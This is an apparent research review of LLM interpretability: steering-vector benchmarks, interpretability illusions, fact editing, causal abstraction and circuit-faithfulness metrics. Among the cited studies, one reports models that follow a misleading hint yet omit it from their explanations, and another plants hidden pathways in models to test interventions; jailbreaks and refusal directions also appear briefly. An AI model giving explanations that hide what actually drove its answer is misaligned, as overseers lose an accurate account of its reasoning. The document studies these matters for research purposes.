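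In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) asks how much steering is possible under a fixed limit on lost accuracy. The study covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Its steering vectors are averages of the differences between paired examples. For each behaviour, Raj first picked the layer where steering worked best. He then looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping accuracy on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of normal, allowing for sampling error. Finally, he tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

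The effects on behaviour ranked similarly on the old and new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Settings stayed within the limits on lost accuracy less reliably. Only 37.5 per cent met both requirements again with the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7 per cent at 3 points and 76.8 per cent at 5. Part of the failure at 1 point may be statistical noise. If steering changes 100 answers out of 1,500, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays the same, but the margin of error is more than a point. Settings that passed could still harm abilities that the three benchmarks don't test. Their effects on free-form text were also uneven, because Raj had measured behaviour by the model's choice between two given answers.

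*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It tested 23 methods on AxBench's concepts and the same two Gemma models, and combined 11 measures of harm into one figure. These included fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some recent steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's own overall score. One of them, A-PSR, acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. But no steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also doing more harm, at least when all 11 measures count equally.

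That result doesn't make prompting better for every purpose. A-PSR raised the concept rating on the larger model by 1.3 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on measures that each run from 0 to 1. Somebody who needs a very strong effect might accept that loss. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the gains. Some of the side effects must therefore depend on what the direction represents, rather than being general damage from disturbing the activations.

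Side effects may be predictable if they are systematic. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were common and often one-way, with steering towards A changing B but not the reverse. Their size depended mainly on the target behaviour. Ong and colleagues used the unsteered model's activations to predict whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, and their predictions were much more accurate than simple baselines.

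### Agent tasks

Most steering benchmarks grade a single reply, but models increasingly work as agents that call software tools over many turns. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in five areas, including tool use, mathematical reasoning and recognising unsafe actions.

The gap between prompting and steering was largest for following instructions. Cai and colleagues chose five rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase or ending with "Hope this helps!". The prompted models received the rule in words, while the steered models received only the user's question and a vector derived from examples with and without the rule. Prompting succeeded 90 to 96 per cent of the time, while the best steering method for each model succeeded 28 to 39 per cent of the time. No steering method produced the "Hope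 this helps!" ending.

In the tool-use test, the model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool existed. It then received the missing information or tool and had to make the correct tool call. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method made slightly more correct first decisions than prompting (42.0 per cent against 40.5) but completed the follow-up less often (16.3 per cent against 24.5). A benchmark that stopped after the first reply would have ranked the steering method above prompting.

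Steering slightly outperformed prompting in conversations with several turns. The best steering method for Qwen3-8B succeeded in 10.5 per cent of 600 conversations and prompting in 9.5 per cent, a difference of six conversations. On Gemma-2-9B the difference was one conversation. Steering also beat prompting by one to two points at classifying actions as safe or unsafe on two of the three models. In other tests, steering changed the targeted behaviour but made the model worse at the task. One vector shortened Llama's mathematical reasoning by 23 per cent, but accuracy fell from 51 to 34 per cent.

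### Concept list, strength, layer and judge

A steering score depends on several choices besides the method, so the ranking of methods can change from one benchmark to the next. In AxBench, probes steered worse than both difference-in-means and SAEs. In the instruction-following test by Cai and colleagues, a probe was the best steering method on two of the three models, and on the third it scored 30 per cent against the SAE's 19 per cent.

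A method's steering score can also depend on which concepts are on the test list. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, wrote targets at three levels of detail. For personality, a broad target is to express autonomy, a narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". They scored replies much as AxBench does, but from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means scored 3.10 for broad personality targets, slightly ahead of a plain prompt at 2.99. For the narrowest targets, difference-in-means scored only 0.05, while the prompt scored 3.17. RePS, which trains its vector on pairs of good and bad answers, dropped less, from 3.04 for broad targets to 2.12 for the narrowest.

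Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why prompting does so well on AxBench, whose concepts come from SAE labels and are often narrow. They also scored the models without steering. Gemma-2-9B already scored 1.61 for broad sentiment targets, so a method that scores 2 there has improved on the unsteered model by only 0.39.

Steering success depends on the kind of concept as well as its breadth. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had a judge rate each from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak think that a vector can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply knowledge about a person. A benchmark would therefore favour steering or prompting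 depending on whether it tested traits or public figures. The ratings also ignore coherence, so steering's higher score on traits doesn't mean its outputs were better overall. Across all the behaviours, coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

Bas and Novak found that as they increased steering strength, a trait usually became more visible, then less visible as the text broke down, while coherence fell throughout. Benchmarks differ in how this strength is chosen. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept, whereas Yang and colleagues chose one per method when they tested how well steering carries over to other languages. A method whose best strength varies widely between concepts will look worse if it has to use one strength for all of them. Readers can easily confuse the two approaches. Jørgensen and Hansen present their separate tuning for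 each feature as a departure from AxBench, although AxBench's strengths were also specific to each concept.

The layer can matter as much as the choice between methods. In AxBench, difference-in-means scored 0.322 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.158 at layer 31. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models for every method that acts at a single layer. That is about halfway through the larger model but three quarters of the way through the smaller one, where AxBench's results suggest that difference-in-means works less well than at an earlier layer. Prompting doesn't require choosing a layer, so a poor choice always puts steering at a disadvantage when the two are compared.

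Finally, the judge makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards cavalry while asking it to reword the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". The reply mentioned a hungry horse. The judge gave it 1 for fluency and 1 for relevance but 0 for the concept, which made the total 0. A 1 for the concept would have made the total 1. AxBench averages five replies per concept, so that one rating would change a concept's average by 0.2, more than the SAEs' average for the whole benchmark. Over 500 concepts, such errors leave the ranking intact only if they affect all methods equally. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared the judge with a group of Danish students, who gave somewhat higher scores. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

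## Steering success without a correct explanation

Prompting and fine-tuning change a model's behaviour without explaining it, but neither involves a claim about the model's internals. The harder cases are those where researchers make such a claim and the intervention works, but the claim is false.

### A dormant pathway in a toy network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output:

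h1 = x,  h2 = 0,  h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

The output always equals x, which reaches the output through h3. The value h1 is also a copy of the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The value h2 could change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

Suppose that researchers look for the place where the network stores x by patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. They replace only the component along one direction and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. The two hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But consider the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h3 at all. The components along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v:

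(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is what it would be if v held the network's variable. Yet patching h1 alone gives (5, 0, 1), patching h2 alone leaves (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 both times. Patching them together along v works because h1 differs between the two runs and h2 can affect the output. This patch sets h2 to 2, a value that no input would produce. Makelov and colleagues call the h1 direction disconnected, the h2 direction dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

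Real models have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues tested this model on unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something to somebody. The correct completion is the other name, "Mary". Earlier work on the circuit for this task had traced information about the order of the names to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, and found almost no role for the MLP in layer 8.

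They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries this information. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the intended output when patched. They ran it once on the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP and once on the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

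| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect anything by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training had stored the variable there.

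### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that Makelov and colleagues found ordinary facts about how networks spread information across many values. They also object that the test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and patches what is left, would reject correct answers too.

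In the toy network, h3 is the direction (0, 0, 1). It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. When Wu and colleagues patch with only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the network's true variable as an illusion.

However, the figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one before patching. Wu and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse, but the output is then 5 and h3 passes. The false direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling the rest gives the same vector. Without rescaling, the false direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the true direction's 1.8. The test can't identify the right direction in the toy network with or without rescaling.

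Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy example depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden layer gives the false direction the role of h3. They reply that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The case that the illusion is real therefore depends on evidence from outside the toy example, mainly the earlier work on the circuit and the failure of the whole-MLP patch.

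Wu and colleagues also think the effect in GPT-2 is too small to matter. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream direction. They add that a large percentage reduction may mean little if the model barely preferred one name to begin with, but here the model favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Cutting the logit difference by 46.7 per cent would leave roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer.

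Still, the low figure supports the case for causal efficacy, because a grader who counted changed answers would have rejected the MLP direction. This example therefore doesn't show a false explanation with a high steering score, but a second experiment comes closer. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. But they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on, and would probably fail on any other fact.

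### Editing facts where they are not stored

Earlier work on factual knowledge also provided evidence that a method can control a model's behaviour without correctly explaining it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which aims to locate where a model stores a fact. They add noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model loses the answer, and then restore the original activations at a few layers. They take a larger recovery of the right answer as evidence that those layers hold more information about the fact. They also introduced ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. They used the average tracing results to choose which layer to edit.

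In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and tracing explained 1.6 per cent. Adding tracing to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points.

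ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain within most layers. The strong influence of the layer probably comes mainly from failures at the last one. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship between tracing results and editing success when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. The near-universal success of the edits is more telling, because if people can install a false fact at almost any layer, success at one layer is no evidence that the true fact was stored there.

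Makelov and colleagues later showed that a ROME edit often has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP, and that this direction relies on a component disconnected from the model's output. When they removed that component, every success score fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway and leaving the original fact in place.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the question from facts to truthfulness. They started from an earlier method that selects the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the model Alpaca-7B, where a probe best separates true answers from false ones, and adds a difference of averages to each. They compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16. The selected heads steered much better, and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. On its own, this result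 would be good reason to think that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

They then replaced the averages with the best edit they could find at each location, by fine-tuning the model with changes allowed only at the heads being tested. The selected heads now did about as well as fine-tuning without that restriction, but in many cases so did the random heads that had failed before. When only one head was edited at a time, five of 24 randomly sampled heads matched the unrestricted result, and a probe did not do well at any of those five.

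The first comparison was misleading because it used poor edits. An average computed at a head with little information about truth is mostly noise, so it steers badly whether or not the head can influence truthfulness. The experiment covers only one model and one behaviour, and the trained edits are more flexible than an ordinary steering vector because their strength depends on the input. Even so, as the edits improved, their success became weaker evidence of where the behaviour was located, which is awkward for anyone who grades explanations by control.

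### What a successful intervention leaves open

Joshi and colleagues describe these problems as failures of identifiability. Evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out the alternatives. More often it leaves an equivalence class, a set of explanations that researchers can't tell apart with the available experiments. In the toy network, an experimenter who sees only the outputs of patched runs can't distinguish h3 from the false direction, because patching either one gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

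Their account of refusal applies the three rungs of Pearl's ladder. On the first rung, accurate prediction shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer. On the second, a successful intervention doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. A claim on the third rung concerns a single case, such as which change in the activations would have led the model to refuse a prompt that has just jailbroken it. Researchers can find out by rerunning the prompt with one activation changed and everything else fixed, but the answer may not hold for the next prompt.

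Steering a model with a vector v doesn't establish that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable", though researchers often draw such conclusions. Joshi and colleagues point out that v may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. The label also depends on the examples. If the honest answers in a set of examples are also the more formal ones, those examples give no reason to label v "honesty" rather than "formality".

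In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues judged that 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5 per cent) used language from a higher rung than the method reached. Typically, activation patching showed that a component affected the output, and the paper claimed that the component "encodes" something or was "the circuit".

The figure is less reliable than it looks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations, and people checked only 43 claims against the papers. When seven language models classified all the claims again, their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set. They give 47 to 54 per cent as the robust range, but the same Claude model found a gap in only 41.9 per cent of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt. The coding rules also made no allowance for hedges,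 so "may encode" counted as much as "encodes". Those rules put "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues recommend to other researchers puts it on the first, so many of the gaps would have disappeared if they had used the checklist.

### Different directions with the same effect

Steering vectors give a direct example of an equivalence class. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of adding a random perpendicular vector to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, using 100 new prompts per trait on a Llama and a Qwen model. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in effect was between 0.06 and 0.16 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. In an earlier round with five vectors, one average exceeded that threshold, at 0.206.

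How surprising this is depends on the length of the original vector. If it has length one, like the random vector, their sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original, so a large change of direction barely changes behaviour. If the original is much longer, adding the random vector hardly changes its direction. The result doesn't imply in either case that a random direction would steer by itself. The likelier explanation is that most random directions have little effect on later layers, much as h1 has no effect on the toy network's output.

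By contrast, each of the separate refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found raised refusals on its own. The model seems to have either several distinct directions that control refusal, or a single one that many directions partly overlap with.

An ignored component is harmless to somebody who only wants to steer the model, but not to somebody who wants to read it. In the toy network, steering with the sum of h1 and h3 has the same effect as steering with h3 alone, because no later part of the network uses h1. But a reading along that sum includes h1, which in this network is another copy of x. In a language model, the ignored component could be anything that varies between prompts, and a steering test would not reveal it.

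### Activations outside their normal range

The toy patch worked by setting h2 to a value that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The same happens for almost any shape if researchers patch enough pairs.

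Grant and colleagues then found that three common techniques move activations in real models away from their natural distribution: patching along a difference of averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. Steering can move them much further, since people choose the steering strength α, and some published experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

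An experiment can still be informative if it pushes activations outside their normal range. Grant and colleagues call the departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Its importance also depends on the claim being tested. An unnatural activation is a serious problem for the claim that the model uses a vector to refuse harmful requests, but not for the claim that the vector can make the model refuse.

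In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to test how readily interventions use them. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before, but they can push the answer either way if an intervention drives the later layers into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to determine whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

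DAS often worked through the planted pathways. When these pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes at choosing between "he" and "she" got most of their effect from them. On subject-verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS uses gradient descent to find whatever changes the output, and a planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

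Makelov and colleagues had disagreed with Wu and colleagues about whether unmodified models contain such shortcuts. Liu and Chen found very few in these models. For standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended on later units being outside their normal range. The exception came when they barred DAS from its original solution and from the directions in which activations vary most. About 30 per cent of its successes on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B then looked suspicious, although nobody can confirm that the mechanism was wrong without a planted pathway.

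So far this supports Wu and colleagues' view of how common the problem is. But the check was only reliable when the planted pathways drove units outside their normal range, where it caught 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that depended on those pathways. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it caught at most 2.6 per cent. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some models and failed in others.

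Keeping the edited activation close to natural ones isn't enough to prevent this either. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to trigger a shortcut, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

### Controls for steering claims

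Defenders of causal efficacy can accept all these results and reply that they count against careless experiments. One vector changing one output isn't enough evidence for a claim about a mechanism. Researchers should also check that random directions don't have the same effect, that unrelated behaviour doesn't change, and that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt.

Further checks can turn a steering result into good evidence. For example, Makelov and colleagues found a residual stream direction in GPT-2 that kept most of its effect after they removed its disconnected part. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the later attention heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The heads known to supply the information about name order also write along it. The claim therefore rested on how the direction connects to the rest of the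 model, as well as on its power to change the answer.

Random directions are a weaker control than they seem. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studies whether a model that has followed a misleading hint uses the hint again when it explains its answer. The hint stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. It raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, which almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted very accurately which option the hint had named. Intervening on this direction during the explanation had a clearly larger effect than intervening on random directions matched to the geometry of the activations.

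However, when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels, the resulting direction carried no information about the hint but still reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Much of the original effect must have come from features that the procedure picks up whatever the labels are. The experiment had therefore not established that the explanation uses the hint, though the model may still use it in some other way.

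Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each intervention changes the activations, because directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. A fourth model passed the main test on one measure, but the real direction and its control had made edits of different sizes, so the larger effect might just reflect a larger edit.

With these controls, researchers grade a method by how much its effect exceeds that of a well-matched control, so the method with the highest raw score may not rank first. For example, Liu and Chen tried to repair DAS on GPT-2 by adding a penalty for pushing later layers away from their natural activity. On the pronoun task with pathways that drive units out of range, ordinary DAS succeeded 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and nearly all its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. With the penalty, DAS succeeded 87 to 89 per cent of the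 time, and fewer than 5 per cent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Ranking the two versions by steering success would have put ordinary DAS first, even though it almost always used the wrong mechanism.

The penalty didn't help when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions the model really uses. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes on that task still ran through the planted pathways. Transfer tests wouldn't expose the false direction in the toy network either, because it works for every possible pair of inputs.

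Controls also can't establish what a direction represents unless the prompts distinguish between the possible interpretations. To test whether the refusal direction represents refusal or danger, researchers need prompts where one occurs without the other, such as harmless requests that the model declines because it can't carry them out. A stronger effect on the original harmful and harmless prompts wouldn't help decide between the two interpretations.

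## Faithfulness to the model's computation

An explanation of a model's behaviour is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. A chat model asked how it added 17 and 25 will probably describe adding 7 and 5, writing down the 2 and carrying the 1. This description is plausible because people learn the method at school, but its plausibility is not evidence that the model's layers work this way. Geiger and colleagues call explanations with no connection to a model's internals "just-so stories". The explanations that Eftekharizadeh collected were unfaithful at least by omission, because they almost never mentioned the hint that had changed the answer.

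Tests of faithfulness score an intervention by whether it has the predicted effect rather than the desired one, and often the prediction is that nothing will change. Suppose somebody claims to have found where a model stores the carried 1 in addition, and intervening there always lowers the tens digit of the answer. The intervention controls the output reliably, but if the answer should have stayed the same in half of the test cases, the claim fails in those cases.

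### Interchange interventions

The usual test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which researchers compare each result with the output of a hypothesised algorithm. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, apply it to two-digit addition:

1. They write down the algorithm. The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds the carry to the two tens digits and works out the final digit separately.
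2. They align the carry with the model's activations. This means choosing a layer, a token and an invertible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They then nominate one or more of those coordinates as the carry. If the map is a rotation, each coordinate is a direction in activation space.
3. They swap the carry. The model first runs on a source input, 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and the researchers record the nominated coordinates. Then it runs on a base input, 17 + 25, where the carry is 1. They put the recorded values in place of the nominated coordinates, convert the result back into an activation and let the later layers finish.
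4. They make the same swap in the algorithm. With a carry of 0, it gives 32 for 17 + 25 instead of 42. The swap counts as a success only if the model also answers 32.

Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the model's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

If the source had been 38 + 44, its carry would also have been 1, and the model should still have answered 42. If the researchers had swapped the whole activation, the model might have answered 77, the sum for the source input, which would have been a failure no matter how large the effect was.

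The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers found no set of individual neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's intermediate steps, but they found a match after rotating the activations within a layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps between the network and the algorithm, so a network may implement an algorithm under one class and not under another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal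 Meaning?* (2026) adds that a claim about where the network represents each variable requires a further alignment that assigns each variable its own part of the network.

Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. If a model gets some sums wrong, researchers can keep a simple addition algorithm and treat the wrong answers as errors, or write a messier algorithm that reproduces them. Strictly, the network implements the messier one, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple one may still explain more and lead to better predictions. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping every input the model gets wrong, so a high score on their test is no evidence that an explanation covers the model's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

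### Causal scrubbing and circuit metrics

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests only an explanation's predictions that certain changes inside the model won't affect its output. Every explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to some parts of the model. If an explanation says that one part holds only the carry, then replacing that part's activation on 17 + 25 with its activation on 38 + 44, which also carries a 1, should make no difference. If the explanation gives another part no role, that part's activation can be replaced with one from any input. Researchers make all the replacements that the explanation permits, working backwards from the output, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

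A large loss of performance counts against the explanation. A small loss is harder to interpret, because a vaguer explanation permits fewer replacements. For example, the claim that every part of the model matters in every detail permits no replacements, so it would pass with no loss of performance even though it explains nothing.

For circuits, researchers ask how well the proposed parts work when the rest of the model no longer helps. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

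f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to a second, counterfactual input, and N is the full model. To measure m(C), researchers replace all activations outside the circuit C with those from the counterfactual input. To measure m(∅), they replace every activation. Suppose the preference is 3 in the full model, 1.8 for the circuit and −3 with everything replaced. Then f is (1.8 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8.

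A circuit scores above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. Researchers disagreed about whether this is good, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores, both calculated over circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, so 0 is best, and it penalises values above 1 as much as values below it. CPR measures how well a method finds the parts that make a model good at a task, which is close to causal efficacy. CMD is the better measure of faithfulness, because a faithful account has to include the parts that lower performance.

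Neither score guarantees that the circuit includes everything relevant. Wang and colleagues, who described GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John in 2022, added a test of completeness. For every set of parts K within the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model alike:

|F(C without K) − F(N without K)| should be small

where F measures performance on the task. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if the full model has a spare part that the circuit lacks. When researchers remove the main part, the circuit fails and the model carries on.

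### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark, MIB, covers GPT-2's name-completion task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between components matters. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check which connections each method identified. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81 and random choice scored 0.44. Patching every connection individually scored only 0.28, although it measures the effects that the faster methods estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at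 a time may miss how they work together.

The choice of ablation can matter more than the choice of method. On the name task in GPT-2, one method's circuits had a CMD of 0.03 when researchers searched for them using activations from counterfactual inputs, and 0.29 when they used average activations. Mueller and colleagues graded both with counterfactual activations, which favoured the first. Miller and colleagues had warned in 2024 that circuit faithfulness scores shift with such details. The counterfactual input also helps define the task. If it contains a random name in place of one of the two in the sentence, researchers are testing a different ability, namely whether the model prefers the right name to a random one. The benchmark makes methods comparable by fixing the ablation, but this doesn't establish that the ablation is the right one.

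Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition built on the benchmark. One team combined several methods' estimates and raised the CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD was no better, at 0.03. Elsewhere the two scores reversed the ranking. For multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a method that selects whole components had the highest CPR, at 1.87, while a method that selects connections scored 1.00. On CMD the first scored 0.33 and the second 0.09. (The methods must have used different circuits for each score, since circuits with an average f of 1.87 are nowhere near 1.)

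The benchmark's other half uses interchange interventions to locate single variables. One set of tests is about cities. If researchers replace the variable for Paris's continent with that of an Asian city, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. Half of the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. In the multiple-choice test, the variable is the position of the right answer, so after the swap the model should give the letter at the new position in the base question. The table gives the accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

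| What researchers swapped | Continent | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 75% (83%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected entries of the activation | 68% (80%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected SAE features | 64% (72%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole activation | 53% (62%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

Swapping the whole activation, the most drastic intervention, has the lowest average score for all three variables because it also changes what should stay the same. DAS, the gradient-descent search involved in the dispute over interpretability illusions, does best. It has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the test uses, whereas an SAE learns its features without any information about the algorithm.

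Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than the plain entries of the activation. Bad labels explained part of the SAEs' poor performance in the earlier steering results, but they can't explain this result, because a trained selector picked the features without using the labels.

Every method did badly on the carry. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that rotations can't isolate. In the competition, one team added non-linear steps to DAS during training. Average accuracy on continents rose from 75 to about 84 per cent, but the only variant the team tried on the carry scored 53 per cent, no better than before. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map may find a variable that isn't in the model.

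### Alignment maps that fit any network

The warning rests on a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). If the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that at every layer some activation would produce each possible output. The other assumptions are mild, such as that the network has enough neurons. Under these conditions, the map can carry out the algorithm itself by, in effect, recovering the input from the activation, computing the answer that the swap should give, and supplying an activation that leads to that answer.

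The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that could not. They used the name-completion task and an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task, though less accurately. A model with 410 million parameters began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the first step.

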